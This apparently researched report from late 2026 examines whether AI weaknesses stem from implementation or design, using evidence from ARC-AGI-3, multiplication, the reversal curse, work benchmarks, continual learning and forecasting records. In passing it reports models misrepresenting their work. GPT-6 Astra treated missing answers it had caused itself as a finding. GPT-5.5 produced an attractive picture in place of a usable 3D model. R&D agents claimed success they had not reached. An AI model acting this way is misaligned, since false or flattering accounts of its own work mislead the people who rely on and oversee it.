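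These are the failures Marcus would predict, since the models matched surface patterns from training instead of finding a rule. They faded within months. At launch the best score was 0.50%, as Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, reports. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives 1.5% around the start of June. The later scores depend heavily on the software around the model:

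| Date (2026) | Model | Standard setup | Setup that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

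(Mowshowitz gave 79% for Fable 5.2 on the standard setup in November. The 81.2% comes from Faisal's report on the results ARC Prize published on 4 December.)

### What the gap between the setups shows

GPT-5.6 Sol's low score puzzled OpenAI's staff in July, and they found the cause of the gap that month. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the standard setup deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the setup also began deleting the oldest moves.

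OpenAI changed both settings by keeping the reasoning and replacing the deletion with compaction, in which the model summarizes a long record and continues from the summary. The same model then scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and wrote about a sixth as much text.

GPT-6 Astra gives a more detailed picture, because ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports both setups at six levels of reasoning effort:

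| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Cost | OpenAI's setup | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

More reasoning mostly helps in the standard setup but hardly matters in OpenAI's, where the lowest score is far above the standard setup's highest. Memory raised scores more than any amount of extra reasoning, and it made the test cheaper. It may also explain the odd result in the first row, where no reasoning beats a little, because a model that does less of its thinking in private may put more of it in the notes that the software keeps.

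Since the parameters were the same in both columns, the last 37 points meet the strictest standard for an implementation limit. The model already had the ability, and the setup hid it. *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, by Strands Agents, reports a similar result for an older model, Claude Opus 5. The model scored 99.95% with software that let it keep a full log of each game, search the log and write scripts, compared with 30.16% on the standard setup. This comparison is less reliable because Strands Agents is promoting its own product and apparently ran only the 25 public games, on which models tend to do somewhat better than on the hidden ones.

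People still supplied part of the solution, compaction, but it contains nothing about games, and OpenAI also uses it in ChatGPT and in its programming tool, Codex. ARC Prize's technical report on the test describes a more specialized aid from the launch, a scaffold developed around a few public games. It raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The scaffold's designers had, in effect, solved the first game for the model. According to ARC Prize, Tufa Labs, which won the ARC-AGI-3 contest, found that its hand-built tools made its system worse, and credited better base models instead.

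ARC Prize still keeps the standard setup because it gives every company's model the same information and leaves the model to decide what to write down. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should succeed under those conditions. The people in its study had no notepad either, but they remembered their thoughts from one move to the next. The standard setup therefore tests the unusual skill of leaving good notes for a reader who has forgotten everything else. Even the best model loses almost a fifth of the score on it.

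That skill has improved very quickly too. Between March and November the best standard score rose from 0.50% to 81.2%. The software stayed much the same, and a scoring change in April added about half a point, so most of the progress must have come from the models. ARC Prize attributed Opus 5's jump to stronger reasoning, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. The companies have not disclosed how much compute or what training data produced these gains, so the gains don't establish whether scale was responsible.

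The results also do not advance continual learning. In Frieder's ARC-AGI-3 system, which scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard, agents record the rules they have confirmed and ruled out in files that they read later, but the model's parameters do not change.

### Whether the laboratories trained for the test

Critics say such rapid gains came from laboratories practicing for the tests. OpenAI did so openly for the o3 preview, and The Decoder wrote that laboratories were tuning their systems to ARC's specific logic. Hidden test games prevent a model from memorizing answers, but a company can still generate thousands of similar games and train on them. OpenAI states that its two settings do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3, which leaves open whether its training data does.

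One way to look for practice effects is to see whether other scores rose as well. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* compares the new model with GPT-5.6 Sol, released two months earlier:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup (ARC Prize's figures) | 7.8% | 62.7% |
| Terminal-Bench Science (scientific computing tasks) | 22.4% | 64.6% |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 18.1% | 41.4% |
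| OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer) | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 72.7% | 74.1% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (a combination of tests) | 60.9 | 61.2 |

Practice on grid games does not easily explain the large gains in scientific computing and business workflows. But operating a computer also involves unfamiliar screens and hidden rules, and Astra gained only seven points there. One would expect a larger gain if it had become eight times better at learning in new surroundings. Most likely, Astra did improve generally, but its ARC-AGI-3 score exaggerates the improvement, either because of targeted training or because the scoring magnifies the step from failing a game to understanding it.

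Practice is consistent with the implementation view, under which better training data is a remedy. It also lends support to Sutton's complaint about separate repairs and Chollet's about skill gained through extra training. ARC Prize does not regard the result as proof of AGI, because its games are small, have fixed rules and always have a definite goal.

### Four narrower failures

Multiplication is the simplest of the older cases. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit multiplications right, 4% of four-digit ones and none with five digits. They also trained GPT-3 on a huge number of multiplications. It mastered the sizes it was trained on but failed on larger ones, so they argued that transformers match pieces of calculations from their training data instead of learning the procedure.

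Writing out the steps removed much of the problem with multiplication. When Yuntian Deng, a computer scientist, tested OpenAI's first reasoning model in September 2024, it multiplied numbers of up to nine digits reasonably well, while GPT-4o struggled beyond four. Tools avoid the problem altogether, but the most revealing fix was a training method. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng and colleagues (2024) trained a small version of GPT-2 on worked solutions, then removed the steps a few at a time. The resulting model multiplied nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy without writing any steps. Given the right sequence of examples, an old transformer with little more than 100 million parameters could thus do what GPT-4 could not. The limit on what a transformer can compute in one pass still applies to long enough numbers.

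The reversal curse has been harder to remove. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but often could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. To rule out other explanations, they trained models on invented facts stated in one order and tested them in the other. The models did no better than chance, and larger models did no better than small ones.

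Pretraining causes this weakness because training on "A is B" raises the probability of B after A but does little for the probability of A after B. Models easily reverse a fact that is in their context, so a web search solves the practical problem. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva et al., 2024) reduced the weakness by also training on text in reverse order, with names left intact. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie et al., 2025) instead changed the training objective, so that the model learns to fill in missing words anywhere in a text. That model completed poems backward nearly as well as forward, while GPT-4o was much worse backward. Critics have a better claim on this weakness than on any other in this section, because scale alone did not help and both remedies change what the network learns to predict.

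GSM-Symbolic (2024), from Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, tested whether models reason about school mathematics or recall it. It turned 100 questions from a popular test into templates and varied the names and numbers. Many small models lost several points, but the scores of stronger ones barely changed, with GPT-4o going from 95.2% to 94.9%. Adding an irrelevant remark to the questions did more damage. One question asks how many kiwis Oliver picked over three days (44, 58 and 88) and mentions that five of them were smaller than average. The answer is 190, but models often subtracted the five. GPT-4o lost 32 points on such questions, and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, lost 17.5, so reasoning training had cut the loss by nearly half. Some of the remaining loss may come from misunderstanding the question, because every number in a school problem usually matters.

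Apple's next paper, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee and colleagues, 2025), drew a stronger conclusion about reasoning models. It tested them on puzzles whose size the researchers could increase. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of n disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 1,023 for ten disks. The models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero as the puzzles grew. Near that point they also began to reason less, though they had not reached their output limit. Giving them the solution procedure did not help.

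*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply by Alex Lawsen that lists Claude Opus as a co-author, made two objections. The first was that the researchers had required the full list of moves, which can exceed the models' output limit. The second was that some versions of another puzzle, in which pairs of people cross a river, have no solution, because six or more pairs can never get across in a boat that holds three people. When Lawsen asked models to solve the Tower of Hanoi by writing a program instead of listing the moves, they wrote one for 15 disks without difficulty.

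The second objection is correct, but the first explains only some of the failures. If a move takes about ten tokens and the limit is 64,000, the 4,095 moves for 12 disks fit and the 8,191 for 13 do not. Even a model that writes the whole list twice has room for 11 disks, but the models failed before that. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran both puzzles and reached similar conclusions. Models easily solved large river crossings once the researchers removed the impossible ones, but they still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at about eight disks.

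Models fail at long lists of moves because small errors accumulate, as LeCun has stressed, but a scaffold can prevent that. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) had a small model without reasoning training solve the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, and it made no mistakes in 1,048,575 moves. Their software asked for one move at a time and took a vote among several answers. The experiment shows that a language model can carry out a long procedure reliably when people have given it the strategy and divided the work into steps.

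Developers seem to have lost interest in these four tests. OpenAI's tables for GPT-6 Astra include none of them, but they do include a score of 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. A model that failed school problems when their numbers changed would be unlikely to score that high. The score has no bearing on the reversal curse, because mathematics rarely requires recalling a name from its description.

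### Who can claim each fix

| Weakness | What removed or reduced it | What a defender of scaling can claim | What a critic can claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 and 2 | Reinforcement learning, long reasoning, similar puzzles, programs the model writes | The network is still a transformer | Larger pretraining runs had barely helped |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | Further training that companies have not described | Gains came fast, with the same simple software | The training may have targeted such games |
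| ARC-AGI-3, remaining gap | Kept reasoning and compaction | The same parameters could already do it | The memory is outside the model |
| Multiplication | Written steps, better-ordered examples, calculators | Even a tiny transformer can learn it | Large models did not learn it from text |
| Reversal curse | Reversed text, a different objective, search | New data is enough to reduce it | Scale did not help, and the cures change the objective |
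| Irrelevant remarks | Reasoning training, in part | The loss shrinks as models improve | Early reasoning models still had it |
| Tower of Hanoi | A program, or a scaffold that asks for single moves | The model can do every step | People supplied the procedure |

Most entries in the last two columns are compatible, so the remaining dispute is whether a reasoning model with tools is a new kind of system.

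There is a good case that removing these weaknesses took new methods as well as scale. ARC Prize ranks the invention of reasoning systems with that of language models. Reasoning systems are trained to get answers right, not only to imitate text, and they can use their own output as working memory. Tools add a reliability that training can't provide, because a Python interpreter always follows its rules. A proof checker rejects every invalid step, so the guarantee that a proof is correct comes entirely from a symbolic program. Marcus has called for combining models with symbolic programs for years.

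The argument against calling these systems a new design is that companies kept the transformer and added only ordinary software and a training method older than language models. A proof checker only checks proofs, so the ideas in them still come from the network. Critics who now count reasoning models as a new design also have to accept that it arrived on schedule, from the same companies and on the same chips.

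Forecasters who work from spending can ask whether a fix needed more compute, without using the word "design". Reinforcement learning and long reasoning needed more, so rising budgets helped to bring them about. Keeping the model's reasoning needed less, cutting the number of tokens by 49% across the games that Astra solved in both setups. Forecasters could not have predicted from spending when someone would change those two settings, although the change would have helped little until training had produced a model that could use it.

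A change of architecture would be harder for defenders to explain, and GPT-6 Astra may contain one. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, called the model "lightly looped" when it came out. A looped transformer sends its input through some of its layers more than once, much as Jolicoeur-Martineau's small network does, which gives it more sequential steps without more parameters. Looping would loosen the limit on what a transformer can compute in one pass. However, Latent Space offered no evidence, and OpenAI credited advances in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment in its announcement, without mentioning loops. OpenAI did report that Astra can solve problems with fewer written steps than its predecessor. Looping would produce that effect, but so would better training, and Latent Space's claim remains unconfirmed.

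According to Faisal, ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing ideas instead of applying known ones. Both sides could make this argument less dependent on hindsight by stating before then whether a looped network, a saved record of reasoning or a code interpreter would count as a new design.

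## Weaknesses that remain at the end of 2026

If a weakness comes from implementation, test scores should rise from one generation of models to the next, and jump when developers add the right training or software. If it comes from the design, scores should level off while compute keeps growing, or improve only on cases close to the training data. A single low score fits either explanation, so the useful evidence is a series of scores on the same test. In late 2026 most such series covered only a few months.

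### Epoch AI's own work

On 17 November 2026 Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), its latest attempt to have AI do its staff's jobs. Hong tested six models, including the two that top the Epoch Capabilities Index, and none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

The previous round, in October, tested models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as planning a research project (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) puts the number of tasks at 11. Models had to find the context and use the tools themselves. The score is the share of items they satisfied on the checklist that Epoch AI would apply to a person's work, and 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with 65% on average.

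Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back all of this work by AI models if a person had submitted it. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but still drew a chart cluttered with information. Models generally did better at clearly defined work, such as programming and data analysis, than at work that takes judgment.

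A score of 65% does not mean that AI is two-thirds of the way to doing the job, because the missing items may be the hard ones. There is also a simple arithmetical reason why finished tasks lag behind quality. Suppose a task has ten items and a model has the same independent chance of satisfying each:

| Chance of satisfying one item | Chance of satisfying all ten |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 80% | 11% |
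| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Real items are not independent, but the pattern should be similar. The number of finished tasks can stay near zero for years while quality improves steadily, and then rise quickly. A finding that no task met the standard is therefore not evidence of a plateau.

How fast AI is improving is harder to establish than how capable it is now. In February, Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) described three tasks that AI failed. Claude Code rebuilt an interactive economic model as a working website, but its results were vastly different from the original's. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article that was still stilted and inaccurate after about 40 comments from an editor. ChatGPT Atlas copied the text of an article into the newsletter software but made up the footnotes. The researcher who ran the tests gave AI a 5–10% chance of succeeding at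 each task by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by dates ranging from late 2027 to early 2029.

Epoch AI graded the February and October tasks differently, so the two rounds cannot be used to calculate a growth rate. Between the rounds, models did become good enough at one task, making basic charts, for Epoch AI to partly automate it. Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so Epoch AI has dropped the task from the test. Removing solved tasks lowers the average score on those that remain, so the average alone does not show this kind of progress.

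Both views predict that models will be weakest at open-ended work. A defender of scaling would say that developers have trained models less on such work because a program cannot grade it, while a critic would say that judgment needs a kind of generalization that models lack. The October scores are not enough to tell which explanation is right. If Epoch AI keeps the open-ended tasks fixed, later rounds could settle the question by showing whether the gap between open-ended and clearly defined tasks closes.

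### Freelance projects

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* covers more kinds of work and has a longer record. It describes 240 projects that professionals had completed through the freelance website Upwork, in fields including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three trained evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work.

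At launch the best system, an agent called Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Anthropic's models show the trend since then:

| Model | Acceptable projects | Approximate number out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.8% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

The score roughly doubled in each of the last two steps, within months. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and 5.2, so 15.8% probably understates what the best models could do by December. With so few projects, chance alone could move Fable 5's result by four or five points in either direction.

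Some of the gain came from the setup. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the newest models worked on a full desktop with more than 30 professional programs and had up to 24 hours for each project. A separate AI critic inspected the work and sent it back for revision. The spending cap rose from $30 a project in the original tests to $50, or $150 for Fable 5 because it costs more per token. Nobody has published a run of an old model in the new setup, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from the models. This matters little on the implementation view, which counts better software among the remedies, but it matters more for forecasting scores from training compute.

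Most of the work still falls short of a professional standard. In the original analysis, some projects failed in more than one way: 46% of failed projects were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete, 18% had unusable files and 15% were inconsistent, for example because a house's design changed from one view to another. Fable 5's files are usually better than those. Its engagement ring design looks convincing at first, but the prongs are crudely rounded. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a renovated bathroom, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was bare and misshapen.

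The faked picture also helps explain why progress here may be slower than in programming. To catch it, a judge has to open the 3D file and look at it, and an AI that can't do the work well tends to be bad at checking it too. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until its average agreed with human evaluators on four older models, but it accepted far too many projects from newer ones. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%. Reinforcement learning needs a reliable grade for each attempt, so a developer who relied on this judge would reward work that clients would refuse.

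METR's time horizon does not apply to these projects, because models do not succeed less often on the ones that take people longer. Models take minutes to finish some illustrations and programs that would take a person hours, but they cannot transcribe music or test a real-time video game, which a skilled person can do quickly.

So far the index has followed the pattern expected of an implementation limit. Success rose across model generations, and the newer models produced better-looking floor plans, animations and 3D objects, which suggests that the gain is not confined to programming. A design limit could still cap success well below 100%, but with success at 15.8%, it is too early to tell.

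### Tests that models are meant to fail

Anyone can show that AI has weaknesses by building a test from tasks it fails. Test makers have good reasons to choose such tasks, because a test that every model passes measures nothing, but this choice makes the level of the score nearly meaningless. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) advertised its benchmark of work in 11 lucrative fields by pointing out that the best model scored just 12%. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) reported that the same models win more than 90% of games at the easiest setting and at most 20% at the hardest.

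Selection also distorts the rate of change. If a model has a 50% chance of passing each of 100 tasks, it will fail about 50 of them on a single run. If a test maker then keeps only the failed tasks, the model's score on the new test is zero. On a second run, the same model will pass about half of those tasks and score about 50%, without having improved. Real test makers usually run several models more than once, which reduces this effect but does not remove it. A sharp rise in scores soon after a test's launch is therefore weaker evidence of progress than the same rise later.

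Scores on Agents' Last Exam, which draws its tasks from many occupations, are hard to compare. In June 2026 the best agents passed about a quarter of the tasks. In September, OpenAI listed GPT-6 Astra at 59.3%. The same table gives 48.7% for Fable 5, which came out in June, so OpenAI was probably using a more lenient measure, such as partial credit, and the two results don't show that performance doubled. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 53.6% in that table, so OpenAI's own models gained about six points in two months. That is real but modest progress, and much less than OpenAI's scores on interactive puzzles would suggest.

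Comparing models on one test avoids some of these problems. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) describes simulated nine-hour workdays in which agents have to handle changing duties while following an organization's rules. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%. A limitation shared by all language models should hold them back to a similar degree, so the wide spread suggests that training, size or software accounts for most of the difference between them. The results don't show whether improvements in these areas will also let agents complete the remaining 30% of workdays.

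Progress is also uneven within single models. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first across 206 tasks but called it bad at software engineering. Companies have invested heavily in that field, and a program can check much of the work, so a lack of checkable training tasks cannot fully explain what models do badly.

### Hallucination

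If hallucination is mainly a result of how developers train and grade models, newer models should hallucinate less without answering correspondingly fewer questions. If it comes from the models' design, they should keep making errors about rare facts they cannot look up, even when there is no penalty for saying they don't know.

OpenAI reports that the rate on its internal hallucination benchmark fell from 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra. However, the benchmark probably measures false claims models make about their own abilities, so the drop may have little to do with facts about the world. OpenAI says in the same announcement that Astra is a third as likely as its predecessor to misdescribe its own abilities, which is almost exactly the ratio of the two rates. OpenAI also doesn't say how often each model declined to answer, so the drop could reflect more knowledge or more caution.

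People who use the models say that ordinary factual errors have become rarer. Mollick (2026), who used Fable 5.2 before its release, wrote in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that its unevenness was "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". This is one experienced user's impression, though the examples from Epoch AI and the Center for AI Safety are consistent with it. GPT-6 Astra did not invent the missing answers in its experiment, but it drew a false conclusion from its own mistake. GPT-5.5 gave false information in its picture of a bathroom.

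Errors of this sort are harder to find than a wrong birthday, because someone has to redo part of the work. They are also common enough in research that *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) is subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". Owen and Bye asked agents to discover a training method as good as one in a recent paper that the agents had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's gain and used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The comparison is with a single, successful human invention, which most human researchers would probably also fail to match in one project.

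The data therefore support the implementation view on simple hallucination, but only weakly. Researchers could test it better by asking successive models the same questions about obscure facts, without a search tool, and publishing the shares of right, wrong and declined answers separately. No comparable data series exists for models' false reports about their own work.

### Learning from practice

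Continual learning is the weakness that critics and laboratory leaders most often agree on, and the evidence about it changed faster than the evidence about any other weakness in the second half of 2026. Epoch AI measures it with Earthborne Rangers, an obscure board game played mostly with cards. An experienced person needs two to four hours to play the part of the game that Epoch AI uses. A model plays ten times and can take notes, and its score is the better of its last two games, out of a maximum of 21 objectives.

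In July, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve even over 30 games. Their main mistake was tactical. Damage in this game, called fatigue, removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round this way and gets about 15 rounds a day. Random play loses 3.5 and gets about five. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1, which left them fewer than eight rounds, and they kept making the same errors. They also tried few of the possible decks, although four-fifths of their games were for practice. A written guide to good strategy added only two to 3.5 objectives. (A later, more detailed guide helped more.)

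This looked like a limit of the models' design, because they did not improve despite having a clear goal, many attempts and more inference compute with every game. Epoch AI concluded that inference compute does not overcome every weakness and that models remain fairly limited by what they were trained on.

The pattern lasted only a few months. To isolate learning, Epoch AI compares a model's score after practice with its score when it has just two games and must do its best at once. In July the difference was zero or negative. By October, according to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, several models gained two or three objectives from practice, and Claude Opus 5.5 gained five in one version of the experiment. In December, Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* named Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially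 over ten games.

The human comparison comes from 13 people paid to play under similar conditions. Epoch AI could not make the players forget the game and start over, so it compared their last two games with their first two. They knew that the early games would not count, which may have made their improvement look larger than it was. If so, the models are even closer to human learning than the comparison suggests.

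Small changes in the setup can matter as much as practice. When GPT-5.5 summarized its record after 250,000 tokens instead of near the end of its context, its score rose by 13 percentage points, or nearly three objectives. Fable 5's score fell by 12 points with the same change. Generality Labs, which audited the test for Epoch AI, thought that the test might measure continual learning but that it gave the models too little help to do well. Companies have also known about the test since July and could have trained models on similar games. Epoch AI also banned a card that lets a player bypass much of the strategy, after GPT-6 Astra discovered how to exploit it, as the best human player had.

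Even so, the plateau ended without a change in how the models learn. Their parameters stay fixed throughout, and everything they learn goes into notes and summaries. This supports Amodei, who expects learning in context to provide most of what is needed, but it doesn't resolve Sutton's objection, because he wants experience to change the model itself.

The two positions differ on what should happen with much longer practice. If notes are an adequate memory, models should keep improving, as people do over dozens of games. Otherwise, the gains should stop once a model has written down everything it can put into words. Epoch AI ran 18-game versions until September, then dropped them because the extra games had little effect. The auditors had found that models left contradictions in their notes and filled them with irrelevant anecdotes. Those results favor the critics, but they predate the models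 that learn well from practice, and Epoch AI has not reported longer runs with the new ones.

Developers are improving the substitutes for memory. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on a test of finding particular passages in inputs of 512,000 to a million tokens, up from 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This partly addresses one of Patel's complaints, that models get worse as their context fills. OpenAI's programming tool can now let Astra keep notes and search its earlier work, so it can recover details that a summary leaves out. These changes help a model recall what it has read, but they don't show that it can acquire an editor's taste.

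### Learning from few examples

A model can learn efficiently within a task even if it needed an enormous amount of training beforehand, and the 2026 data are almost entirely about learning within a task. On ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline, and OpenAI reported in its announcement that the model did so on 96% of the levels. Taking actions is the only way to learn about these games, so the number of actions directly measures how much experience a system needs. By that measure, Astra learned faster than the typical successful person.

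Epoch AI's graphic design task suggests the opposite. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples but did not pick up the style, and Epoch AI lists finding patterns in examples among the things models do worse. Feedback may explain the difference. A game responds to every move, so a model can immediately test its guess about a rule. A model that has only a folder of good charts gets no feedback when its own chart is too crowded. Human designers learn partly from colleagues' corrections, which the test did not include.

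Some weaknesses disappear so suddenly that learning within the task cannot be the reason. On a test of reading printed string quartets, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.19 out of 1, and GPT-6 Astra scored 0.84 two months later. OpenAI does not say what changed, but training on sheet music is the most likely explanation. Such a jump would be expected if the weakness was an implementation limit. Chollet and Sutskever would also expect it, because they accept that companies can add a skill with enough training. However, they deny that the next skill will then need less training, and no company has published how many examples its models needed for each skill.

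Models still show no sign of human-like efficiency in pretraining. The scaling law predicts that larger models of the same kind will be little better, so this inefficiency remains the best candidate for a limit set by the models' design, even if customers rarely notice it.

### Physical action

Robotics has the least data on progress. All the tests above are done on a computer, and the Remote Labor Index excludes projects that need physical labor, so rising scores on these tests are little evidence about robots. A useful series of tests would give successive models the same physical tasks, with enough attempts to detect a change. With only 100 attempts, chance alone can easily move a success rate by several percentage points.

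LeCun argues that text leaves out the physical world. If he is right, language models will control robots badly, and more text will not help much. A trial tests this prediction better when the model has to set the force in every joint than when it chooses the next movement from a menu, which takes far less physical knowledge. Simulators also leave out much of what makes real objects difficult to handle, such as worn grips and soft packaging.

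Speed is a separate obstacle. In OpenAI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra takes roughly 40 minutes on a typical OSWorld 2.0 task, down from 75 for its predecessor. Delays are tolerable in office software, which waits for the next click, but not in physical tasks such as catching a falling glass. Slowness is probably also why models have trouble testing real-time games. Faster chips and smaller models can shorten the delay, so this part of the problem looks like a matter of implementation.

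Factory work suits robots because the same parts arrive in much the same way all day. Marcus's objection is about unusual cases, so a more informative trial would move the robot to an unfamiliar factory with different parts and measure how far its success rate fell. Even without such changes, factory work requires high reliability. On a line that handles one part a minute, a robot that succeeded 96% of the time would need someone to step in more than twice an hour.

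## How each side reads the record of past predictions

Nobody can yet know whether the remaining weaknesses will disappear as the earlier ones did, so both sides cite past predictions. Marcus says that he saw the limits of scaling years before the industry did. His opponents say that critics keep declaring that progress has hit a wall while the models keep improving. Readers can judge these claims more easily by checking the same things for every prediction: what someone said, when, how precisely, and what happened. A prediction without a date or a measure cannot be proved wrong, so it deserves little credit when something like it comes true.

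### The 2021 forecasts that were far too low

In August 2021 a research group offered prizes to forecasters for predicting the best scores AI would reach on four tests. One was MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best model then scored 6.9%. The first results came in at the end of June 2022:

| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
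| Recognizing actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognizing images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The forecasters had not expected a score of 52% on MATH until 2025, so progress came about three years earlier than they predicted. The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside their 90% confidence ranges. A separate team with a strong record had given only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50% on MATH by 2026.

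The forecasters had very few earlier models to extrapolate from. Google's Minerva, which set the new record, was very large, but Google had also trained it further on mathematical text and had it write out its steps. AI fell short of the forecast only on the altered images, which were the only test of robustness, and this fits the critics' usual complaint. Forecasting became easier with another year of data. *AI forecasting two years in* reports that the true scores for 2023 fell near the middle of the range the contest organizer had predicted, at the 41st percentile for MATH and the 66th for MMLU.

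### Marcus's predictions

Marcus made his best-known prediction in March 2022 in an essay for the magazine Nautilus, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022). The title is firmer than the text, in which he wrote that deep learning "may already be running into scaling limits". He wrote that scaling had begun to falter on measures of truthfulness, reasoning, common sense and toxicity. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) added predictions about the AI business. He had made two more in 2024, one about mathematics, which he cites himself, and one while rebuking an OpenAI employee, which Häggström (2026) recalls in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*.

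| Marcus's claim | Date | Precision | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling is faltering on reasoning | March 2022 | Names the ability, but no test or date | The best MATH score passed 50% within four months |
| Scaling is faltering on truthfulness | March 2022 | The same | Users report fewer simple errors, but few comparable data exist |
| AI will very likely need to manipulate symbols | March 2022 | No date, and no rule for what counts | Models now write programs and use proof checkers |
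| Suggesting that AI might solve the Riemann hypothesis misleads the public | September 2024 | No date | A mathematician proved it with AI 26 months later |
| Methods that rely on checkable answers will help mathematics more than other fields | 2024 | Gives a direction but no size | Correct so far |
| AGI is increasingly unlikely in the near term | February 2025 | "Near term" has no end date | Correct so far |
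| "Expect a major correction, possibly soon" | February 2025 | No date or size | AI revenue soared in 2025, and Marcus wrote of a stock market correction in November 2026 |

The part of the 2022 essay closest to a testable forecast did badly. Reasoning scores jumped within months, and GPT-4, which used far more training compute than GPT-3, came out a year later. His prediction about checkable answers deserves the most credit, because he made it when the first reasoning models were new, and the fastest gains since then have been in mathematics and programming.

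The prediction of a correction is hard to act on or test without a date. An investor could have responded to it by selling everything in February 2025. By the end of that year, the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had grown from about $6.4 billion to $30.4 billion. The words "possibly soon" are compatible with a fall in share prices 21 months after the warning, but also with almost any other outcome.

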